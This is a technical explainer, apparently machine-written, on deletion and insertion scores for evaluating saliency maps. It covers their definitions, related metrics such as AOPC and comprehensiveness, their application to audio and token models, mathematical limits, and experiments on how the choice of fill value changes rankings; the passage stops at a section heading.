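# Deletion and Insertion Scores for Saliency Explanations, and Where They Fail on Audio and Token Sequences

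## How deletion and insertion scores are computed

A saliency map, also called an attribution, gives each part of a model's input a number that estimates how much that part mattered to a particular output. The parts are pixels or patches for an image classifier, stretches of time or bands of frequency for a sound classifier, and words or fragments of words for a language model. Deletion and insertion scores test these maps without a human judge. The deletion test removes the parts that the map ranks highest and measures how fast the model's output falls. The insertion test starts from an emptied input, puts the same parts back, and measures how fast the output recovers.

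Three kinds of methods are commonly used to make a saliency map. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each input value changed very slightly. Occlusion methods cover parts of the input and record the drop in the output. Attention methods use the weights with which a transformer, the network design behind most current language and speech models, combines information from different positions. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that a gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the same value would move the output, and that attention weights can often change without much effect on the prediction. Occlusion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, as can the deletion and insertion tests.

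The tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior for a particular input. Faithfulness can differ from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. For example, if a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is faithful, but it scores lower when compared with a box that a person drew around the car.

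### From region perturbation to RISE

The test predates its current name. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted an objective measure of heatmap quality to replace judgment by eye. They ranked the regions of an image by heatmap value, overwrote them with random values starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the classifier's score. Each region was a nine-by-nine-pixel square, and they replaced the first 100, about 15.7% of the image. They also ran the test with the regions in random order. This control matters because almost any damage lowers a classifier's score, so only the difference between the two results is evidence about the map.

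Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test the two-part form that later papers cite. RISE itself (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a way of making maps. It draws many small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges each one smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, crops it at a random offset, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier. A pixel's importance is roughly the average output over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible:

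$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $M_i(\lambda)$ its value at pixel $\lambda$, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ the average mask value, and $f$ the class probability. The coarse grids keep the number of possible masks manageable and avoid the erratic outputs that masking single pixels can cause.

Both papers tested a map-making method that some of their own authors had developed. Samek and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, and it beat the two alternatives. RISE matched or exceeded its competitors. Testing their own methods does not make the tests unfair, but RISE builds its maps by darkening parts of an image, as the deletion test does, so both rely on the same assumption about what removal means.

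### The procedure

Computing the deletion score requires an input, a model, a saliency map and a fill value, which replaces each removed part of the input. The computation has four steps.

1. Rank the parts from most to least salient.
2. Overwrite the first batch with the fill value, then the second batch as well, and continue until nothing of the original remains.
3. Run the model on the intact input and again after every batch, and record the output each time.
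4. Plot the outputs against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ of $K$ equal batches are gone, so that $x^{(0)}$ is the intact input. Joining the recorded points with straight lines gives

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

For insertion, let $z^{(0)}$ be the emptied input and $z^{(k)}$ the same input with the $k$ most salient batches restored:

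$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(z^{(k-1)})+f(z^{(k)})}{2}$$

A good map gives a low deletion score, because the output collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

Each curve requires $K+1$ runs of the model. Removing pixels one at a time from a 224 by 224 image would take 50,177 runs. The pseudocode in *Supplementary material for RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes a fixed number of pixels per step. The units, the fill value and the step size together form the removal rule. Two papers with different removal rules measure different quantities, even if both call the result "deletion".

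RISE's deletion test sets removed pixels to zero, while its insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it region by region. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because regions pasted onto a plain canvas have sharp edges that can mislead a classifier. For example, an oval patch may be classified as a balloon. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Later experiments show that the choice of fill can change the results.

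Both scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the parts of the input. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) sharpened a map from a broad glow to a small bright spot without changing the ranking, and both scores stayed the same. A map that rates two words at 0.51 and 0.49 therefore scores the same as one that rates them at 0.99 and 0.01. They also describe dividing all the outputs on a curve by the largest one before integrating. For a single input and a single fill, this rarely changes which map scores better, but it changes an average over many inputs because those on which the model had low confidence then count as much as those on which it had high confidence.

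### A clip with four segments

Suppose a sound classifier gives a four-second clip a probability of 0.90 for "dog", and the barking is mostly in the second and third seconds. Map A ranks the seconds 2, 3, 1, 4, and Map B ranks them in reverse order (4, 1, 3, 2). The test silences one second at a time.

| Seconds removed | Output, map A | Output, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
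| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For map A, the four slices under the curve have average heights of 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and their mean is the deletion score, 0.30. For map B, the heights are 0.875, 0.775, 0.50 and 0.20, which gives 0.59, so map A has the better (lower) score.

The score of 0.30 means little by itself. The classifier still gives "dog" a probability of 0.10 when the clip is silent, and the test takes only four steps, so even a map whose first removal brought the output down to 0.10 would score 0.20. Finer steps or a different fill value would change this minimum, so a deletion score needs to be compared with others for the same input under the same removal rule.

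If insertion also uses silence, it needs no new runs. Restoring second 2 to a silent clip gives the same clip that map B's deletion test reached after three removals, with an output of 0.30. Continuing in this way, map A's insertion outputs are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, and the area is 0.59. With the same fill, insertion gives the same curve as deleting in the reverse order and reading the outputs backwards. This doesn't hold for RISE, which starts insertion from a blurred image, so a gap between its two scores can come from the fill values as well as from the map.

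The two tests can also favor different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of one method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and reports that sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts at the real image and stays near it, while insertion starts at an arbitrary image far from the real one. That argument applies only to the early part of the curve, since deletion also ends at an empty image. *TimeREISE* (2022) applies both tests to time series, starting insertion from the average value, and the ranking of methods also differed between the tests. There, however, noisy, spiky gradient maps did well on insertion.

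### Related scores

Papers often call the deletion order "most relevant first". The opposite order, "least relevant first", starts by removing the parts the map scores lowest, so the output should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. For map A, this reversed order gives the outputs in map B's column.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop in the output where deletion averages what remains:

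$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

*Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) uses this form with eleven points on the curve. A higher AOPC is better. AOPC gives nearly the same information as the deletion score with the sign reversed if removal continues until the input is empty, but it depends only on the top of the ranking if removal stops early, as in Samek and colleagues' test.

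Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on text. They replace the curve with a single cut. Let $R$ be the parts that an explanation selects, for instance the top two. Then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x_R)$$

where $s$ is the model's probability for its original prediction, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the selected parts, and $x_R$ is the input with nothing else. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that taking the evidence away hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the evidence alone almost preserved the prediction. The second name misleads many readers: a *low* sufficiency score means that the selected parts suffice.

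Soft versions of these two scores use the map's values as well as its order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set them out for language models. Each word's internal vector survives with a probability equal to its saliency, between 0 and 1, and otherwise becomes zero. The model then predicts the next word, and the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, compares this prediction with the original one. With $\Delta_0$ for the distance when every vector is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance when salient words tend to survive, and $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ for the distance when salient words tend to vanish,

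$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS stands for normalized soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalized soft comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for the original sufficiency score.

### Sound, tokens and generated text

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure values. At 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech models, one second of audio contains 16,000 values. Most audio models instead work on a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each time and frequency. Software computes the spectrogram by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. Each window becomes one column of the grid, called a frame. The hop size is the time between the starts of neighboring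 frames.

The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them, finely at the low end and coarsely at the high end. A common formula is $m = 2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$, with $f$ in hertz. An increase of 100 Hz covers about 133 mels when it starts at 100 Hz, but only about 24 when it starts at 4,000 Hz. A log-mel spectrogram groups energies into bands of equal width on this scale and takes the logarithm of each band's energy. With a hop of ten milliseconds and 80 bands, one minute of sound becomes 6,000 frames and 480,000 cells. A test may remove single cells, whole frames or longer stretches of time, and each choice is a different removal rule.

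Text models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens already produced. For an input $x$ and an output $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the log-likelihood of the whole output is a sum over tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)$$

Many speech recognizers work in the same way, with sound as the input and a transcript as the output.

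Generated text complicates the test in two ways. First, a classifier needs one map for its one answer, but each generated token can have its own map, so a transcript of 200 tokens may need 200 deletion curves. Huang and Chan reduce the computation by scoring every fifth token and averaging. Second, damaging the input can change the output text, and the token being scored may no longer appear. Fixed-response scoring avoids this by keeping the original output fixed and measuring how probable it remains.

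The alternative is to have the model produce a new transcript and count its errors. The word error rate (WER) is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "turn the lights off" and the transcript is "turn lights off now", the transcript omits "the" and adds "now", so the rate is 2/4, or 50%. These insertions and deletions are transcription errors and are unrelated to insertion and deletion scores.

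### Which output to measure

The function $f$ in the formulas can be any number that the model produces, and the choice affects the result. RISE uses the probability of the class that the map explains. Shanklin and colleagues also allow the logit, the raw class score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The class stays fixed in either case. If the original answer was "dog", the curve plots the score for "dog" even after "cat" scores higher. A probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so it can stay the same while every logit falls by the same amount.

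Log-probability, the usual choice for generated text, gives heavy weight to changes in small probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both lower the natural log-probability by 0.69, although the first removes 45 percentage points and the second removes one. The choice of scale can therefore reverse a comparison. Suppose two deletion curves start at 0.90 and end at 0.005, one passing through 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30 and the other through 0.80, 0.20 and 0.005. The first has the smaller area, and so the better deletion score, when the curves plot probabilities, but the second does when they plot log-probabilities.

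Some tasks have no single class probability to track. An object detector proposes many boxes, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) compares the original detection with the closest proposal on the damaged image. The similarity score multiplies the overlap of the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities and, where the detector supplies it, by its confidence that the box holds any object. *TimeREISE* plots classification accuracy, which can only describe a whole dataset, not a single input.

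### When higher is better and when lower is

Whether a higher or lower score is better depends on the quantity on the vertical axis. The table applies the definitions to the four-second clip, with silence as the only fill value. In the last two rows, the model's label changes whenever the probability of "dog" falls below 0.5, and the curve is 1 when the label has changed and 0 otherwise. Map A is better in every row.

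| Score | Map A | Map B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, class probability | 0.30 | 0.59 | Lower |
| Insertion, class probability | 0.59 | 0.30 | Higher |
| Least relevant first, class probability | 0.59 | 0.30 | Higher |
| AOPC | 0.56 | 0.33 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, top two seconds | 0.70 | 0.20 | Higher |
| Sufficiency, top two seconds | 0.20 | 0.70 | Lower |
| Deletion, changed labels | 0.88 | 0.38 | Higher |
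| Insertion, changed labels | 0.38 | 0.88 | Lower |

The last two rows follow Huang and Chan, who remove or restore 5% of the tokens at a time over 20 steps and record how often the predicted label flips. In their tables, higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion, the reverse of RISE. This is correct for label flips, because a good map makes the label flip early under deletion and return early under insertion.

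LEAF-X, a method that explains speech recognizers through their attention weights, is a harder case. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) score it with "D-AOPC" in *Listening with Attention* and state that lower is better. Their appendix builds the score from the drop in a token's log-probability when the top-ranked frames are removed. The average of those drops would be *larger* for a better map, as with ordinary AOPC. The published values are also rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, but the definition doesn't include a step that reverses the direction. An area under the remaining log-probability would be lower for a better map, so the stated direction may well be right and the written definition incomplete. The paper's deletion plot shows the increase in word error rate, so a steeper rise is better there.

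In their paper on HETA, a method for language models, Pramanik and colleagues mark AOPC, Soft-NC and Soft-NS as higher-is-better. One of their appendix tables also has a column headed "Faithfulness" in which lower is better, because the column measures an error. The accompanying text calls this quantity a faithfulness loss, and their theoretical section treats faithfulness as an error, namely the gap between the drop in log-probability that the map predicts and the drop that occurs.

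Their soft scores include a Soft-NC of −1.48 for one method on Llama-3.1 70B and a Soft-NS of −0.22 for another on GPT-J. Neither value is possible under Huang and Chan's formulas, where one score is a ratio of distances and the other cannot fall below zero. The scores must be calculated or rescaled differently in the two papers, so their values are not comparable even though the names and arrows match.

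## What mathematics shows about the scores

Some properties of deletion and insertion scores follow from their definitions and hold for every model. Other results come from models small enough to solve by hand. These prove that a problem can occur, but they don't show how often it occurs in trained networks.

### Only the order counts

Both scores depend only on the order of a map's values, whatever the model and fill value. Gomez and colleagues therefore proposed three further measures that also use the values themselves. Two are based on calibration. A map is perfectly calibrated if the ratio between any two saliency values equals the ratio between those two parts' effects on the class score. Deletion Correlation removes the parts in the usual order and computes the linear correlation between their saliency values and the drops in class score as each is removed. Insertion Correlation does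 the same with the gains as parts are restored to a blurred image. The third measure, Sparsity, doesn't use the model. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and divides the maximum by the mean, so a map with one small bright spot scores high.

For the four-second clip from the previous section, the successive drops under map A's order are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. If the map's values in that order are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, Deletion Correlation is 1 and Sparsity is 2.5. If they are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, Deletion Correlation falls to 0.76 and Sparsity to 1.5. The deletion score is 0.30 in both cases because the order is the same. Correlation is still looser than the definition of calibration, because adding the same constant to every saliency value changes the ratios but not the correlation.

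Gomez and colleagues computed the measures on bird photographs, for six kinds of map on one standard network and for five networks with built-in attention. Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57. Insertion Correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.04, so the saliency values matched the gains about as well as random numbers would. RISE had the highest Deletion Correlation of the six maps but only the fourth-best deletion score, which suggests the two measures capture different things. Low correlations don't show that the maps are bad, since nobody designed the maps to be calibrated. The new measures run the model on the same masked and blurred images as the old ones, so they share any unreliability this causes.

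### The best map depends on the fill value

In a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, each part contributes its value times a fixed weight. Replacing $x_i$ with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, no matter what else is missing. If the test removes the $d$ parts in the order $u_1,\dots,u_d$, the outputs after each removal add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}(x_{u_i}-r_{u_i})$$

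The first removal affects all $d$ of these outputs and the last affects only one, so the sum is smallest when the largest drops come first. If a smaller drop comes just before a larger one, swapping the two lowers the curve at one point and leaves the other points unchanged.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use this argument, in the form of the rearrangement inequality, to show that the fill value decides which map-making methods are optimal. Their Proposition 3.1 covers a fill of zero, where the drop is $w_i x_i$. Four methods rank the parts of a linear model by exactly this quantity, so all four reach the lowest possible deletion score:

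- gradient times input;
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the fill to the input and multiplies by the distance;
- occlusion;
- RISE.

A plain gradient map ranks by $w_i$ alone and can do worse. A corollary extends the result to insertion.

A two-part input is enough to show the effect of the fill. Let the weights be (3, 1), the input (1, 4) and $b=0$, so the intact output is 7.

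| Fill value | Outputs, first part removed first | Outputs, second part removed first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 3, 0 | Second part first |
| −1 | 7, 1, −4 | 7, 2, −4 | First part first |

The best order changes at a fill of −0.5. Both answers are correct, because each describes how the output differs from the model's output at that fill. Both fills are also realistic choices, because software often shifts inputs so that their average is zero. A fill of 0 is then the average input, and black or silence is a negative number.

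Proposition 3.2 concerns noise, and its proof has a sign error. Here, removing a part adds a random number to its value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The proposition states that two methods minimize the expected deletion score: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. But the noise averages +½, so each removal changes the output by $+w_i/2$ on average, and the expected sum is

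$$d\,f(x)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

This is lowest when the part with the smallest weight is removed first, the reverse of the gradient's order. In the example, removing the first part first gives average outputs of 7, 8.5 and 9, while removing the second part first gives 7, 7.5 and 9. The gradient map ranks the first part highest, so it gets the worse score. The proposition would hold for noise between −1 and 0. With noise centered on zero, every order ties on average.

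The broader conclusion still holds after the correction. The best order depends only on the weights under this noise, but on the weights times the inputs under a zero fill. For the same weights and the input (4, 1), the best order removes the first part first under a zero fill and the second part first under the noise.

Neural networks can represent linear models, so no one could prove that the fill is irrelevant for networks in general. How much it matters for a trained network has to be tested. Picard and colleagues found that it matters a good deal for deletion in their tests on image classifiers, which the next section describes.

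### Redundant parts and parts that only work together

In a linear model each part has a fixed effect, but most real inputs aren't like that. For example, a recording is cut into ten segments, and a detector outputs 1 if it detects the word "fire" and 0 otherwise. The word occurs in two segments, and either one is enough. A map ranks one of these segments first and the other last. On insertion, the output jumps to 1 after the first step and stays there, so the score is 0.95, the best possible. On deletion, the second copy keeps the output at 1 until the last step, so the score is also 0.95, which is the worst possible.

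Now suppose the detector responds only when the audio contains both words of the command "lights off", which are in different segments. The same kind of map, which ranks one key segment first and the other last, now scores 0.05 on both tests. That is the best possible deletion score, because removing one word breaks the command, and the worst possible insertion score, because the command is incomplete until the last segment is inserted.

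| Position of the two key segments | Insertion, either suffices | Deletion, either suffices | Insertion, both required | Deletion, both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| First and last | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ninth and last | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Random order, on average | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Only a map that ranks both key segments at the top gets the best score in every column. The insertion score doesn't change if a map misses the second copy of "fire", and the deletion score doesn't change if it misses the second half of "lights off". Comparing with a random control doesn't help here, because the first-and-last map does worse than random on deletion in the "fire" case, even though its top segment alone is enough for the answer.

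*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formally defines sufficiency and necessity. A set of parts is $\epsilon$-sufficient if the average prediction stays within $\epsilon$ of the original when those parts are fixed and the rest are drawn from a reference distribution. A set is $\epsilon$-necessary if replacing it with draws from the reference distribution brings the average prediction within $\epsilon$ of the prediction for a fully emptied input. Each copy of "fire" is sufficient but not necessary alone, while each word of "lights off" is necessary but not sufficient alone. A map scores well on insertion if it lists a sufficient set early, and on deletion if it lists a necessary set early.

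Redundancy also affects how methods build their maps. Covering either copy of "fire" alone doesn't lower the model's output, so occlusion that covers one segment at a time gives all ten segments a value of zero, and the ranking depends on how the software breaks ties. Long recordings and texts often contain such repetition, and a later section describes the same redundancy in language models.

Different maps score well in the two cases. When the evidence is redundant, maps that spread over every copy get better deletion scores. When the model requires all the evidence together, one sharp peak is enough for a good deletion score, while maps that spread over the evidence get better insertion scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* reported this second pattern on photographs. The model might have required all the evidence together there, although the fill could produce the same pattern.

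### An exact formula for the area

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derived a formula that covers both cases. Start from the emptied input. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gain from restoring part $i$ alone, and let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the gain from restoring $i$ and $j$ together minus their two separate gains. Larger sets have interaction terms defined in the same way. If the test restores $n$ parts, the outputs along the insertion curve add up to

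$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{u}\,(n-\lceil u\rceil+1)\,\Delta_u$$

The sum runs over all sets $u$ of parts, and $\lceil u\rceil$ is the position of $u$'s last member in the ranking. For the empty set, $\Delta_\varnothing$ is the output for the emptied input and the position is 0. This total differs from the averaged area in the previous section only by a constant and a scale factor, so both rank maps identically.

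An interaction thus contributes its full value to the insertion score once its last member returns. For "fire", each copy has a gain of 1 and the interaction is −1. When the second copy returns, its gain and the interaction cancel, so its position does not affect the score. For "lights off", both separate gains are zero and the interaction is +1, so the score depends only on the position of whichever word returns last.

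If the parts don't interact, the model is additive, and sorting the parts by their own gains gives the best order for both tests. If both tests also use the same fill, the averaged insertion and deletion scores always add up to the sum of the model's outputs on the intact and emptied inputs, so comparing the two sums is a quick check for interactions. In the four-second clip, the outputs add up to 1.00 but map A's scores add up to 0.89, so the seconds of that clip must interact. For "fire", the first-and-last map's scores add up to 1.90 while the outputs add up to 1, which also shows interactions. Matching sums don't prove that a model is additive, since positive and negative interactions can cancel.

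Hama and colleagues also calculated the average area for a random order. Without interactions, it equals the area under a straight line between the first and last outputs. Positive interactions lower the insertion average and negative ones raise it, which is why the table's random row shows 0.32 and 0.68 rather than 0.50. The random control therefore has to be run rather than estimated from a straight line.

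### When a Shapley ranking is the best one

The Shapley value of a part is its average gain over all the orders in which the parts could return, and the widely used method SHAP estimates it. For additive models with a fixed fill, ranking parts by Shapley value gives the best possible insertion score. Hama and colleagues prove that the same holds for any strictly increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. If the function also has a positive slope everywhere, ranking by integrated gradients also gives the best score.

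With other interactions the guarantee fails. Their counterexample has three parts with separate gains of 3, 2 and 1, and an interaction $A$ between the first two. The Shapley values split the interaction equally, giving $3+A/2$, $2+A/2$ and 1. If $A=-1.5$, the first two parts overlap and the Shapley order is 1, 2, 3. Restoring the parts in that order raises the output from 0 to 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a larger area, because once part 1 is back, part 2 adds only 0.5 while part 3 adds 1. The same reversal occurs for any $A$ between −2 and −1. Hama and colleagues stress that this doesn't make either quantity wrong. The Shapley value averages a part's gain over many situations, while the area uses the gain in only one.

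Even a linear model can lose the guarantee if the fill depends on the rest of the input. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, replace each missing part with its expected value given the parts still present. In one of their settings, the model is $f(x)=1.5x_1+x_2$, and the two parts each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. For the input (1, −2), the output is −0.5. Given only the first part, the expected second part is 0.6 and the expected output is 2.1, which misses by 2.6. Given only the second, the expected output is −3.8, which misses by 3.3. Kwon and Zou score a ranking by its total error along the curve, so restoring the first part first is better. But the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, and ranking them by absolute value puts the second part first. Restoring one part also changes the expected value of the other, so the fill creates an interaction that the model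 doesn't have. The range of inputs with a wrong Shapley order grew with the correlation.

A map with the best score can still mislead someone who reads only its top few entries. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that the optimal ranking contains the best set of every size if those sets are nested, meaning that the best set of two contains the best single part, and so on. Additive models meet this condition, but it fails for the following model with a three-part input. Part 1 alone gives an output of 0.6, and adding either part 2 or part 3 doesn't change the output. Parts 2 and 3 each give 0 alone but 1.0 together, and all three parts give 1.0. The best insertion order starts with part 1 and scores 0.57, while starting with parts 2 and 3 scores 0.50. The top two parts in the best order therefore give an output of only 0.6, although parts 2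 and 3 would give 1.0.

Møller and colleagues also state that insertion equals one minus deletion when both use the same fill. This is true of their deletion curve, which removes the *least* important parts first and plots the loss of similarity to the original output. The two scores of 0.95 for "fire" show that it isn't true of the RISE deletion score.

### What one number per part cannot express

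Many saliency maps look as if their values can be added up. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how large the resulting errors can be. For any set of input parts, the deletion error is the gap between the actual drop in the model's output when the set is removed and the drop predicted by adding up the map's values for that set. The insertion error is the same kind of gap for the rise in output when the set is added to an empty input. The paper then adds up these errors over every possible set.

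"Lights off" shows the difficulty with two parts. Removing either word, or both, lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the values $a$ and $b$ would have to satisfy $a=1$, $b=1$ and $a+b=1$. No values satisfy all three equations, and the total deletion error is at least 1. The deletion theorem of You and colleagues covers the product $\prod_{i=1}^{d}x_i$, which is 1 only if all $d$ parts are present. It gives a lower bound, computed from a linear program, on the total deletion error of any map with one value per part.

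For the same model, a map of all zeros has a total insertion error of only 1, because it is wrong only about the complete input. Such a map doesn't rank the parts at all, so a low insertion error can mean little. The theorem for insertion needs a slightly more complex model, the sum of two products that share some parts. If the parts are divided into three groups of equal size, the first product is 1 only if every part in the first and second groups is present, and the other is 1 only if every part in the second and third groups is present. A linear program again gives a lower bound on the total error.

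You and colleagues also conjecture, from curves fitted for up to 20 parts, that the errors grow exponentially with the number of parts. The number of sets grows exponentially too, so the totals make the errors look worse than the averages do. At 20 parts, the fitted deletion total is about 185,000 over 1,048,576 sets, or 0.18 per set, which is substantial. For the two-product model with 18 parts, however, a map of all zeros has a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, which is negligible.

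The theorems concern sums of a map's values, but deletion and insertion scores use only the order of those values. A map can therefore score well even if its sums don't correctly predict the effects of removals. For "lights off", ranking the two words first gives the best possible score on both tests, although no choice of values predicts the effect of every removal.

Assigning values to groups of parts removes the error. A polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups, as You et al. prove. For "fire", the groups are the first copy, the second copy and the pair, with values 1, 1 and −1, which match the terms in Hama et al.'s formula. A model with interactions among every subset of its $n$ parts could need almost $2^n$ groups, too many for a person to read.

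### What carries over to large networks

The area formula is exact for any network, but its number of terms doubles with each added part. There are 1,024 ways to keep or empty ten segments, and the deletion and insertion tests together cover 20 of them when they use the same fill. For the 6,000 frames of a one-minute spectrogram, the fraction covered is practically zero. The formula can explain a strange score after the fact, but predicting a large network's score requires the interaction terms, which are too numerous to measure.

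Møller and colleagues bound the error from computing only some points of the curve, and this bound does scale to large inputs. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and $n$ is now the number of points drawn at random, the chance that the estimated area is off by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. About 185 points therefore give the area to within 0.1 with 95% probability, whether the input has a thousand parts or a million. Under the same bound, getting within 0.01 takes about 18,400 points. That precision can matter, since the deletion scores of the six maps that Gomez and colleagues compared on one network all lay between 0.016 and 0.036.

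*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs, and linear if a part that doesn't interact with others gets the value it would get alone. For questions about the model's behavior near the input, such as whether the output rises when a feature increases slightly, no rule that uses only the map from such a method can guarantee better answers than random guessing across all the models in the class. Ordinary neural networks meet the theorem's assumptions.

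A perfect deletion score doesn't justify conclusions about how small changes to the input affect the output. Suppose a model's only input is the loudness of a tone, which is 1 and is replaced by 0 when deleted. Completeness requires the map's single value to be $f(1)-f(0)$. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 as loudness goes from 0 to 1. Another's rises from 0 to 1 at loudness 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at loudness 1. Both models get the value 0.5 and the same deletion curve, yet a slightly louder tone raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

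This is a worst-case theorem, so a particular trained network may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. A deletion test does this when the question is how the model's output changes if a particular fill replaces particular parts of the input.

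## Experiments that change the fill value

For a linear model, the choice of fill can decide which saliency map gets the best score. Researchers have tested whether this also happens in trained networks, most systematically with image classifiers. They keep the model, images and maps fixed, recompute the scores with another fill, and check whether the ranking of the saliency methods changes. There is still no standard fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains directly on deletion and insertion scores, gives a black image, an average color and a blurred copy as equally acceptable examples.

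### Eleven fills on one network

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 saliency methods on ResNet50V2, an object-recognition network that slides small filters across a photograph. They computed deletion scores on over 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using different fill values.

| Kind of fill | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| One color | Zero, dataset average, dataset median, random color, average color of the image itself |
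| Noise | Uniform, normal |
| Shuffled pixels | From anywhere in the image, from nearby |
| Scrambled frequencies | Strengths shuffled, phases shuffled |

The deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill value. The insertion ranking, computed on 14,000 explanations, hardly changed. A later test used nine fill values and 6,000 explanations on a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens. The deletion ranking was just as unstable there, and the insertion ranking became slightly unstable too.

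Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, had already found much the same with fewer methods. They built 40 removal rules from five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet50, and used them to rank six methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. The 40 rules gave 17 different rankings when the most relevant parts were removed first and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. For example, integrated gradients ranked first of three well-known methods on deletion when patches from other training images filled the gaps, but last when an image generator filled them. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could pick the removal rule under which it ranks best.

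Changing the fill value can show that a ranking is unstable, but not which ranking is right, because nobody knows independently which pixels the network used. Two conflicting rankings may both be correct, as with the linear model. Rankings also omit the size of the differences, so methods with nearly equal scores can swap ranks after a trivial change. And a ranking that stays the same under every fill may still be wrong, which is the concern about insertion.

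### Why insertion looks stable

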